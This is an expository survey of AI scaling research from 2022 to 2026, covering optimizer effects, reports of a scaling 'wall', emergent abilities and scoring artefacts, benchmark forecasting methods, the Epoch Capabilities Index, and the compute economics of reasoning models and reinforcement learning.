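In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the 2020 advice to build very large models on relatively little text. Ferbach and colleagues found that the optimizer, the rule for updating a network's parameters, can also affect how well a model scales. The standard optimizer, AdamW, bases each update partly on an average of earlier ones, typically about the last ten. Ferbach and colleagues argue that ten updates are too few for language, where the useful signal is spread thinly over a long period of training.

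Their alternative, ADANA, lengthens the average as training proceeds. After 1,000 updates the average covers roughly the last 126, and after 100,000 it covers about the last 12,500. A simple version was unstable because random errors built up in the average, so ADANA reduces the average's influence on each update. At the largest sizes, AdamW would have needed up to 40% more compute to match ADANA. ADANA's advantage grew with scale, while the advantages of two rival optimizers, Muon and AdEMAMix, shrank.

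This qualifies Ord's view that better algorithms lower only the constant in front of the power law, since the choice of optimizer also affected the slope within the tested range. But the gain was modest. At the exponents fitted to the Chinchilla experiments, 40% more compute reduces the loss above the floor by only 5% or 6%. Ferbach and colleagues used small batches, and they say that larger batches need further experiments.

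Training a model in stages can have a similar effect. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, took models that they had already trained on D₁ tokens and trained them on D₂ more. In the second stage, they either switched to a new subject, such as code or mathematics, or enlarged the network. After more than 450 runs, they fitted

L = E + A·D₁^(−α₁)·D₂^(−(α₂ − α₃·log D₁))

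More first-stage training gives the second stage a better start, but it also lowers the exponent for D₂, so the loss falls more slowly as second-stage text is added. If the exponent were 0.20 after 10 billion first-stage tokens, 0.15 after 100 billion and 0.10 after a trillion, ten times as much second-stage text would remove 37%, 29% and 21% of the loss above the floor, respectively. A developer with a large enough budget may do better to train from scratch. The finding concerns reused models, so it is not evidence that a single uninterrupted run would depart from its curve.

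A poor training recipe is hard to distinguish from a change of regime, because both put the loss of large models above the fitted line. Hestness and colleagues could check by retuning their largest runs, but few developers could run such a search for a model that takes months to train.

### Reports of a wall

In November 2024, news organisations reported that the latest large models had disappointed their developers. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* summarises what anonymous employees had told reporters. OpenAI's next model, codenamed Orion, had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's new Gemini model was also improving more slowly than expected, and Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. Employees also said that Google and OpenAI had been disappointed with synthetic data, text written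 by other models, and that it had made Orion too similar to its predecessors.

The economist Scott Sumner, who wrote the Econlib post, took the reports as support for his own doubts. He argued that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not learn ten times as much from a hundred. Gwern Branwen replied that the returns had always diminished, that researchers had measured how fast, and that developers used those measurements to design their models. In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, he argues that the phrase "diminishing returns" should mean results worse than the known power laws predict.

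By that standard, the comparison with GPT-3 and GPT-4 is not very informative. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5, the name under which OpenAI released Orion in February 2025, took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With either set of Chinchilla constants, the tenfold increase should lower the loss only about 30% as much as the seventyfold increase did. This assumes that compute was divided well between model size and training data each time, which was not true of GPT-3. Employees who hoped for another improvement of the same size would have been disappointed even if Orion's loss had matched the curve exactly.

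Branwen thought the rumours suggested a problem beyond the predicted slowdown, but he could not tell which. Training might have failed outright, or the company might have used too little compute. The loss might have been as low as predicted while scores on harder tests did not improve, or the scores might have improved without users finding the model more useful. The model might also have predicted text less well than its compute allowed, and only this would have departed from the scaling law.

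Company leaders disagreed publicly about whether scaling was levelling off. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote "There is no wall". Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw no sign of levelling off, though he said that progress could stop at any time. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found his own company, said the age of scaling was over. All three ran companies whose value depended on the answer, and none of them published a loss curve. Willison (2024) quotes a more specific assessment by Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder. Clark accepted that larger models were gaining less on difficult tests, but thought that scaling continued if one also counted the compute a model uses after training.

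### The law, the compute and the value

Ord distinguishes three claims that are often conflated as "scaling": that loss falls predictably as compute grows, that developers keep increasing the compute they use for pretraining, and that each tenfold increase brings a large practical benefit. He thinks the first may well hold without even a bend in the curve, but that the other two have weakened. By his account, pretraining compute for leading models once grew more than tenfold a year and now grows less than threefold.

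GPT-5, released in August 2025, illustrates the second claim. Another hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would have required about 10^27 operations, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5. Epoch data analyst Josh You told Transformer that such a run would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Improving a pretrained model with further training was also much cheaper at the time. Because GPT-5 did not extend pretraining to a larger scale, it provides no evidence about whether the loss curve bends there.

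The practical value of a lower loss is harder to judge. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and in You's view, OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller rivals either. But these models also differed in their later training, so users were not comparing pretraining alone.

Google made the most prominent claim for pretraining when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited the model's gains to better pretraining and better later training, and said he saw no wall ahead. This was evidence against a general plateau in gains from pretraining, but weaker evidence about the scaling law, because "better" could mean more compute, better text or a better training method, and Google did not say how much each contributed.

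### What outsiders can check

Developers publish neither the loss nor the training compute of their leading 2026 models, so outsiders cannot check whether these models lie on the curve. Epoch AI's researchers had expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without publishing the figures needed to check this.

Estimates of compute are too rough to show whether a model's loss follows the predicted curve. Some observers believe that xAI has completed a run of 10^27 operations, while others put it closer to 10^26. With the exponents fitted to the Chinchilla experiments, a tenfold error in compute changes the predicted gap between the loss and its floor by about a third. A model's loss could be off the curve by that much and no one outside the company could tell. Even published losses would be hard to compare unless developers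 measured them on the same text and adjusted for their models' different vocabularies.

A proper test would need a curve fitted before the run, the compute used, and the final loss on text the model had not seen. OpenAI ran such a test for GPT-4 but withheld the compute. The open experiments of 2026 are far smaller. Ferbach and colleagues' largest model took about 7 × 10^20 operations, and a run of 10^27 would be more than a million times larger. Their measurements would not show a sharp break anywhere between those two scales.

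## From lower loss to new abilities, 2022–2026

Forecasters usually want to know when a model will be able to do a calculation, write a working program or pass an exam, rather than how well it predicts text. A loss curve helps them only if lower loss brings such abilities. Researchers measure abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Early benchmark results looked much less regular than the loss.

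*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The paper collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and a larger one suddenly did much better. On a test of short sums and multiplications, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 2 × 10^22 training operations, and Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23. On the 57-subject exam also used to test Chinchilla, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than chance, while models with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

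One test measures whether models can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's design was the cause and suggested trying a network that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM then beat chance without that change, after 2.5 × 10^24 training operations. Too little compute had kept the earlier scores flat, though this had looked like a limit of the method.

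Wei and colleagues did not regard these thresholds as fixed. In one family of models, for example, training on written instructions helped only models trained with at least about 10^23 operations, but other researchers soon got the same benefit from smaller models of a different design.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has 20 parts and counts as correct only if every part is right. If a model gets each part right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^20.

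| Accuracy on each part | Answers with all 20 parts right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy on each part of a question has learned a great deal, but its score on whole questions barely moves. At 80%, it would score zero on a test of 50 such questions more often than not. The score then rises sharply as accuracy on each part goes from 90% to 99%, which looks like a sudden breakthrough.

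Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. The share of fully correct answers jumped with model size, but when the researchers scored the same outputs by number of errors, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more answers fully right than it would have by chance.

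Over 92% of the claimed cases from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, involved one of two marking schemes. One required the answer to match the target exactly, and the other required the model to give the correct option the highest probability. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. The researchers also created apparent jumps in image classifiers that improved smoothly on single pictures, by giving credit only for classifying several pictures correctly in a row.

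However, the product rule alone does not make a rise steep. A model's loss on one part is −log p, so improving from 90% to 99% requires cutting that loss to about a tenth, from 0.105 to 0.010. If the loss fell with model size at the exponent Kaplan and colleagues measured for ordinary text, 0.076, this would take more than 10^13 times as many parameters. At an exponent of 1, it would take about ten times as many. Adding parts to the answer moves the rise to larger models but does not change its width on a logarithmic axis. The largest GPT-3 model in the experiment had only 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a jump between the two implies that the loss on arithmetic was falling far faster than the average loss. All-or-nothing marking explains why the earlier progress was invisible, but the speed of the later progress needs another explanation, such as the theories in which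 networks learn separate skills.

### The jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had already considered the marking explanation and found it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell among small models whose scores were still flat, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But they could not predict from this at what scale the scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that many jumps occur in classification tasks, where an answer has only one part and the product rule does not apply.

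A jump sometimes remains even with better measures. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at many stages of training on the 57-subject exam and a Chinese equivalent. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This conflicts with the result for LaMDA, though the models and tasks were different. The finding also means the loss could serve as a warning sign if someone knew the threshold in advance.

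Chance also affects whether a model acquires an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition from different random seeds, which set a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. On longer sums, the models fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token. The average over many runs could therefore improve smoothly even though each model either learns the skill or fails to. A developer usually makes only one run at the largest scale.

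Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models can never have emergent abilities, and they conceded that the best measure may depend on what people want. For many purposes, people want the whole answer to be correct. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an accountant has little use for a total with four correct digits out of five. Anyone forecasting performance on such tasks has to predict the all-or-nothing score, even if a smoother measure makes the prediction easier.

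### From compute to loss to score

Many researchers make that prediction in two steps. They first fit a scaling law that predicts loss from compute, then fit a second curve, usually S-shaped, that converts loss into a score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for Llama 3. Meta's researchers used training compute to predict the model's loss on the correct options of multiple-choice questions, then used that loss to predict the share of questions it would get right. A similar method uses a series of small models that together need only about 1% of the target model's compute, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

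The second step depends on a stable link between loss and ability. Several groups have found that models with the same pretraining loss tend to do equally well on benchmarks, even if one is larger and the other trained on more text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the link holds across changes in network design, training settings and even how text is divided into tokens, as long as the training data stay the same. This is a serious restriction because developers often change their data.

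Errors in the first step can also grow in the second. Suppose a model's score follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(50·(L − 0.80)))

where L is its loss. A loss of 0.80 gives a score of 50%, and a loss of 0.82 gives 27%. A forecast of the loss that is wrong by only 2.5% can thus miss the score by 23 percentage points. The same error would hardly matter at a loss of 1.0, where the score is near zero.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% gets the question right if three wrong options share the rest equally, but wrong if one of them has 45%. The probability of the correct option improves smoothly in both cases. Schaeffer and colleagues' *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes much of the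 difficulty in predicting scores to this dependence on the wrong options. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) objects to S-shaped formulas in general, because they assume that the average loss contains all the information needed to predict every task. It instead uses a neural network to forecast scores from a model's earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens.

### How often the curves are predictable

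Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often benchmark performance follows a predictable curve. They reanalyzed results from an earlier project that had trained models of many sizes and tested them on 46 tasks. On 18 tasks (39%), performance improved smoothly and lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, performance got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, was noisy, showed no visible trend, or stayed flat before rising steeply.

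Details of the experiment could change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that a second project had also used. On a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second, which offered a different number of answer choices. The text used to measure loss also mattered. Models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve on one task when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but one collection appeared much better than the other when they measured it on computer code.

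The 39% figure is not the chance that a forecast will succeed, because it depends on which tasks the first project happened to include, and a task with no trend among small models may show one among larger models. In the second project, for instance, a yes-or-no reading test had no visible trend because the project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues add that better measurement methods may overcome some of the difficulties, as happened with training neural networks. Still, their results show that a forecaster cannot assume a new task will follow a smooth curve.

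Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, disputed the claim of unreliability. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and dropped the intermediate step, predicting scores directly from compute with

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, C is compute, and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. They first corrected multiple-choice scores for guessing, so that 40% on a test with four options counts as 20%. The formula has the same form as the product rule when the per-part loss falls as a power of compute. OpenAI had used a similar formula to predict GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute.

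The direct formula predicted larger models' scores with an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step curves had often fitted the smaller models better, so a close fit was again a poor guide to how well a method predicted larger models' scores. Across all twelve benchmarks, the direct formula's average error was 4.7%, and for one set of programming problems it was 13.4%.

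The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe and a fixed ratio of text to parameters, and left out results less than five percentage points above chance. They predicted scores only for models with at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. When they trained on web text without the usual mathematics and code, scores in those two subjects fell to chance. Benchmark scores can be quite predictable under such conditions, but those conditions exclude the case that worries forecasters most, an ability that no existing model has shown.

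### Forecasting from near zero

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, took up that case. If every small model scores close to zero, an S-shaped curve can rise almost anywhere beyond them. With two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the standard method predicted that the largest would solve nearly all the problems in a mathematics competition, and it solved 12%. Two-step prediction does not help, because its second curve has to fit the same row of near-zero scores. In a test on school mathematics problems, it missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 percentage points.

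The researchers made the benchmark easier by degrees, for example by showing a model the first tenth of a worked solution, then the first fifth, but never the final answer. Small models that failed the original problems solved some of the easier versions, and their scores rose smoothly with the amount of help. More help had roughly the same effect as a larger model. The researchers fitted one S-shaped formula to model size and help together, then set the help to zero to predict how a larger model would do on the original test. Jones had similarly used small Hex boards to predict results on larger ones.

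The median error fell from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one forecast, the team used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict the score of a model trained with a thousand times as many, and came within 3 points of its actual score of 25.9%. The standard method's forecast was 13 points too low. For this forecast, a stronger model that had seen the solutions helped the small ones choose each word. When most model sizes were trained only once instead of repeatedly, the average error of this method rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

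The forecasts work only if the help reveals differences between weak models. When the researchers simulated giving models the final answer to a random share of the problems, all the models with a true score of zero improved equally, so the forecasts were useless. The method also requires worked solutions and, in its most accurate form, a stronger model, neither of which would be available for an ability beyond both people and existing models.

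### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark is a poor record of progress over several years because scores start near the bottom and soon cluster near the top. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, at which point the best models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer separate them. To address this, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using a method from school testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams.

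The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a·(C − D)))

so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the published scores. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 50% on a hard one. Their scores alone cannot rank them. If a third model took both tests and scored 90% on the first and 10% on the second, the second must be harder. With a steepness of 1 for both, the difference in difficulty is 4.4 units, and B is 4.4 units more capable than A.

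Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, which determines the other values. An index of 150 therefore does not mean 15% more ability than 130, just as 30 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 15. The index also reduces a model's ability to a single number, so it does not show when a model is strong in mathematics but weak elsewhere.

The following values come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The yearly rates are calculated from these values.

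| Model | Release | Index | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

*AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the faster trend seems to have continued without speeding up again. The rates in the table keep rising, but each depends on only two models.

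The April 2024 date is also less exact than it sounds. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI acknowledges that its test for accelerations assumes a single breakpoint, whereas a real acceleration might be more gradual. Because the test fits two straight lines, it would produce a date where they meet even if the trend curved gently.

### A trend is not a scaling law

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper accompanying the index, gives a formula that includes neither time nor compute. Epoch AI calculates capabilities first, then plots them against release dates. Over the period charted, developers bought more compute, changed their training data and improved their methods. From late 2024 they also released reasoning models, which use more inference compute on each answer. In a scaling experiment, by contrast, researchers vary compute, data or model size under a common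 training recipe, so they can measure the effect of the extra resources.

A rough calculation shows why this matters for forecasts. By the estimates that Ord cites, training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and better algorithms have had the effect of a further threefold increase. If the two are interchangeable, effective compute has grown twelvefold a year, and a gain of 15 index points a year amounts to about 14 points for each tenfold increase. If compute growth slowed to twofold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, this relationship would predict about 11 points a year, while extending the trend over time would still predict 15. But the figure of 14 points is only a guess, since the trend doesn't show how much of the gain came from compute. Thompson and colleagues faced the same difficulty with chess programs, whose hardware and software had improved together.

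Plotting the index against training compute would be the obvious remedy, but developers of closed models rarely publish their compute figures. A commenter on Epoch AI's post introducing the index said these figures are especially scarce for recent models. The index's relation to compute is therefore least certain for the models at the top, which matter most to a forecast.

### Fourteen months on the hardest problems

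Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

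The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The scores are not exactly comparable, because some models may have lost marks for correct work on faulty problems. But the change in versions cannot account for most of the rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had solved three problems and all three were kept in the new set, it would have scored only 7%.

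A rise this fast is compatible with steady progress on the index. On an earlier set of FrontierMath problems, GPT-5 nano, with an index of 138.8, scored 8%, and a version of GPT-5 mini, at 142.0, scored 19%. Putting these two results into the formula gives a steepness of about 0.3 per point. Scores on a benchmark that steep would go from 10% to 90% as the index rose 14 points, which takes about a year at the recent rate. This is a rough estimate from two models, and the index is built from benchmark scores, so the agreement is not an independent test.

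A forecaster in July 2025 could not have inferred this from the Tier 4 scores. Models that score 5% on a benchmark may master it soon or take many years, depending on how steeply scores rise as models improve. By September 2026 the test had the opposite problem, because a new model could be far more capable than GPT-6 Astra and score barely higher.

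## Reasoning models and the return of search, 2022–2026

A language model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a one-word answer to a hard problem gets no more compute than a one-word answer to an easy one. In 2022 researchers at Google found that large models solved many more arithmetic problems when the prompt contained examples worked out step by step, because the models then wrote out their own intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. A chain of 1,000 tokens uses roughly 1,000 times the inference compute of a one-token answer, and each step can build on earlier results.

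From 2024 developers also trained models to write useful chains of thought. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program makes attempts and training makes whatever led to success more likely, as in AlphaZero's training on games. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answers. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times, gets it right four times, and earns one point for each right answer. The average score is 0.25, so a right attempt scores 0.75 above average and a wrong one 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable.

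If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The combinatorial explosion could therefore keep training from starting. If a solution takes 20 decisions and the model gets each right half the time, only about one attempt in a million succeeds. If it gets each right 90% of the time, about one attempt in eight succeeds. Reinforcement learning on language models therefore depends on pretraining to make good steps likely.

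At first, reinforcement learning for reasoning models took little compute compared with pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that the Chinese company DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero as on pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3.

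The resulting chains of thought often contain a search. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) extracted the candidate solutions that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote down while working on puzzles. On moderately hard puzzles, it mostly tried wrong solutions before reaching a right one. On easy puzzles, it often found a right solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. AlphaZero's search also follows a network's suggestions, but a separate program records which moves it has tried, whereas a reasoning model can keep that record only in its own text.

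### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the results of reinforcement learning as reliably as others had predicted pretraining loss. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding out 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and the researchers recorded the share of correct answers. In total, their experiments took more than 400,000 hours of graphics processor time.

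They fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where R is the share of right answers after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches with unlimited compute, M is the compute that brings half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. In one comparison, B was 2.01 for their final training method. With B = 2, a run has made 10% of its gain at a third of M, 90% at three times M and 99% at ten times M. Most of the improvement therefore comes within a ninefold increase in compute. Far above M, the remaining gain shrinks as C^(−B), which is a power law like those for loss, but with a much larger exponent and a ceiling in place of a floor.

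Their final method had a ceiling of 0.61, higher than the ceilings of four methods published by other developers. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted its results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, measurements from the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. These extrapolations covered a two- to threefold increase in compute, while OpenAI's extrapolation of GPT-4's loss covered a ten-thousandfold increase. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

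The ceiling can change even when the task stays the same. Starting from a simpler method, the researchers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the network's last layer more precisely, with that change alone. Longer chains of thought and larger batches of problems slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked better at small scale fell behind later, much as Kaplan and colleagues' small experiments had led to misleading recommendations about model size. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's best results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

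It can be hard to tell whether a given run is near its ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted the measurements almost perfectly. Predictions for up to twice the compute were reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. The simpler formula has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail. But the plateau usually lies far beyond the compute available to most researchers, so they usually estimate the ceiling, like the loss floor, from a fitted formula.

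### The price of a longer answer

Toby Ord, who had earlier criticised the charts of pretraining loss, compared reinforcement learning with inference compute in October 2025. He started with two charts OpenAI had published with o1, which showed scores on a mathematics competition for American school students. Using about 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. Ord found similar slopes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on a visual puzzle benchmark, and he treats this rate as typical, although on some tests some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

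A rise from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of a right answer by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1. If the odds keep growing at this rate, in proportion to C^0.6, where C is inference compute, the next hundredfold increase in compute would raise the score from 80% to 98.5%. Chess programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent also grew as about C^0.6. Improvement by search evidently took a similar increase in compute in the two cases, though nothing suggests a common cause.

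Reinforcement learning needed much more compute than inference scaling for the same gain. On OpenAI's other chart, 100 times the training compute raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart covering o1 and o3 supported this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% across four orders of magnitude of training compute. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves performance about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

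This seems to conflict with Khatri and colleagues, who found most of the gain within one order of magnitude. But they kept the model and the training problems fixed, whereas OpenAI's later chart spans two generations of models. If each generation had a higher ceiling, a series of steep S-curves could together look like one long, gentle slope.

Ord also estimated how much more reinforcement learning compute would match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which he puts at about 100 times the pretraining compute. Drawing on Jones's Hex experiments and on Epoch AI, he assumed that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, he estimated a factor of a million. This estimate is very sensitive to the assumed ratio between training and inference. Jones reported that 10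 times the training replaced about 15 times the search, so 100 times the training would replace about 225 times the search. That ratio lowers Ord's estimate to about 50,000, which is still out of reach for a company that already uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once the two use equal compute, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord concluded that the gains from reinforcement learning that needed little extra compute were nearly over, and that further progress from compute would come mostly from longer answers, which users pay for every time. In an early example, most of a reasoning model's improvement came from chains of thought about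 30 times as long, which cost about 30 times as much to produce.

Ord's readers raised several objections. One pointed out that xAI's chart had no numbers. Another thought that pretraining was only pausing until much larger data centres opened, and regarded reinforcement learning as a one-time boost on top. Others expected developers to find more efficient methods, or suspected that they already had and were keeping them secret. One reader replied that an expected breakthrough without a specific mechanism was a guess and did not justify extending a trend.

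Khatri and colleagues' results support part of the case for better methods, since changes of method raised both the performance ceiling and the speed of training. Their results with a larger model also complicate Ord's exchange rates, because a better pretrained model learns more from each hour of reinforcement learning. The value of reinforcement learning compute therefore depends on how much pretraining compute a developer has already used. But these results don't measure how fast reinforcement learning methods improve.

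Extra inference compute can also bring little or no gain in accuracy. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on decisions in the middle of long tasks, where the evidence for the better choice appeared only in later work. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and rose by 2.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models wrote their longest chains of thought on the decisions they most often got wrong. A longer chain helps most when the model can test candidate answers while reasoning, as in much of school mathematics.

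### Errors that multiply

Long chains of thought bring back combinatorial explosion in a new form, because the number of ways to go wrong grows exponentially with length while the right answers remain few. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that models which write one token at a time are bound to fail at long outputs. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a chain of 100 tokens is entirely right only 0.99^100 ≈ 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens 0.004% of the time. The same product rule makes all-or-nothing scores so low.

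*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that real models do not behave this way. They write coherent text many pages long, and later text often corrects earlier text. The argument it disputes assumes that every error is fatal and that errors are equally likely everywhere, but most tokens do not depend on distant parts of the text.

Correcting errors can greatly improve a model's chance of completing a long chain of steps. If a model makes an error in 1% of its steps but later repairs 95% of those errors, only one step in 2,000 leaves lasting damage, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds 95% of the time instead of 37%. Success still declines exponentially with length, though, and a chain of 10,000 steps would succeed less than 1% of the time. Correction therefore allows much longer outputs, but the exponential decline would disappear only if the repair rate improved as tasks got longer.

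An error can also make later ones more likely. When language models multiplied long numbers, they predicted the last digit more accurately after the correct preceding digits than after their own, according to *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024). One suggested explanation is that a wrong digit leads a model to continue with the sort of text that usually follows mistakes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes the effect with a simple formula,

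q_t ≈ q·(1 + c)^(t−1)

where q_t is the chance of failure at step t, q is the chance when everything before it is right, and c measures the influence of earlier errors. With q = 0.1% and c = 0.05, the chance of failure would rise to 1.1% by step 50. Nobody has fitted this formula to a real model, so the numbers only illustrate how quickly such an effect could grow.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) describes growing evidence that models have limited ability to correct their own errors without external feedback. It also suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to repair. LeCun's argument therefore fails as a proof, but it describes a real difficulty, because how far a model gets depends on how many of its errors it can detect.

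### The puzzle experiments

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple measured how well reasoning models solved four kinds of puzzle as the puzzles got larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Checker Jumping swaps two groups of pieces on a line, and Blocks World rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. A simulator checked every move.

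The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its chain of thought, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles while using fewer tokens. The reasoning models did clearly better on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones. Near the size where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

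Within days, Lawsen (2025) responded with a critique, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had marked every such attempt as a failure. For the Tower of Hanoi, the list of moves can exceed the output limit. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 discs but not 13. Some outputs stopped early with a note that the pattern continued. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models solved the puzzle with 15 discs, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

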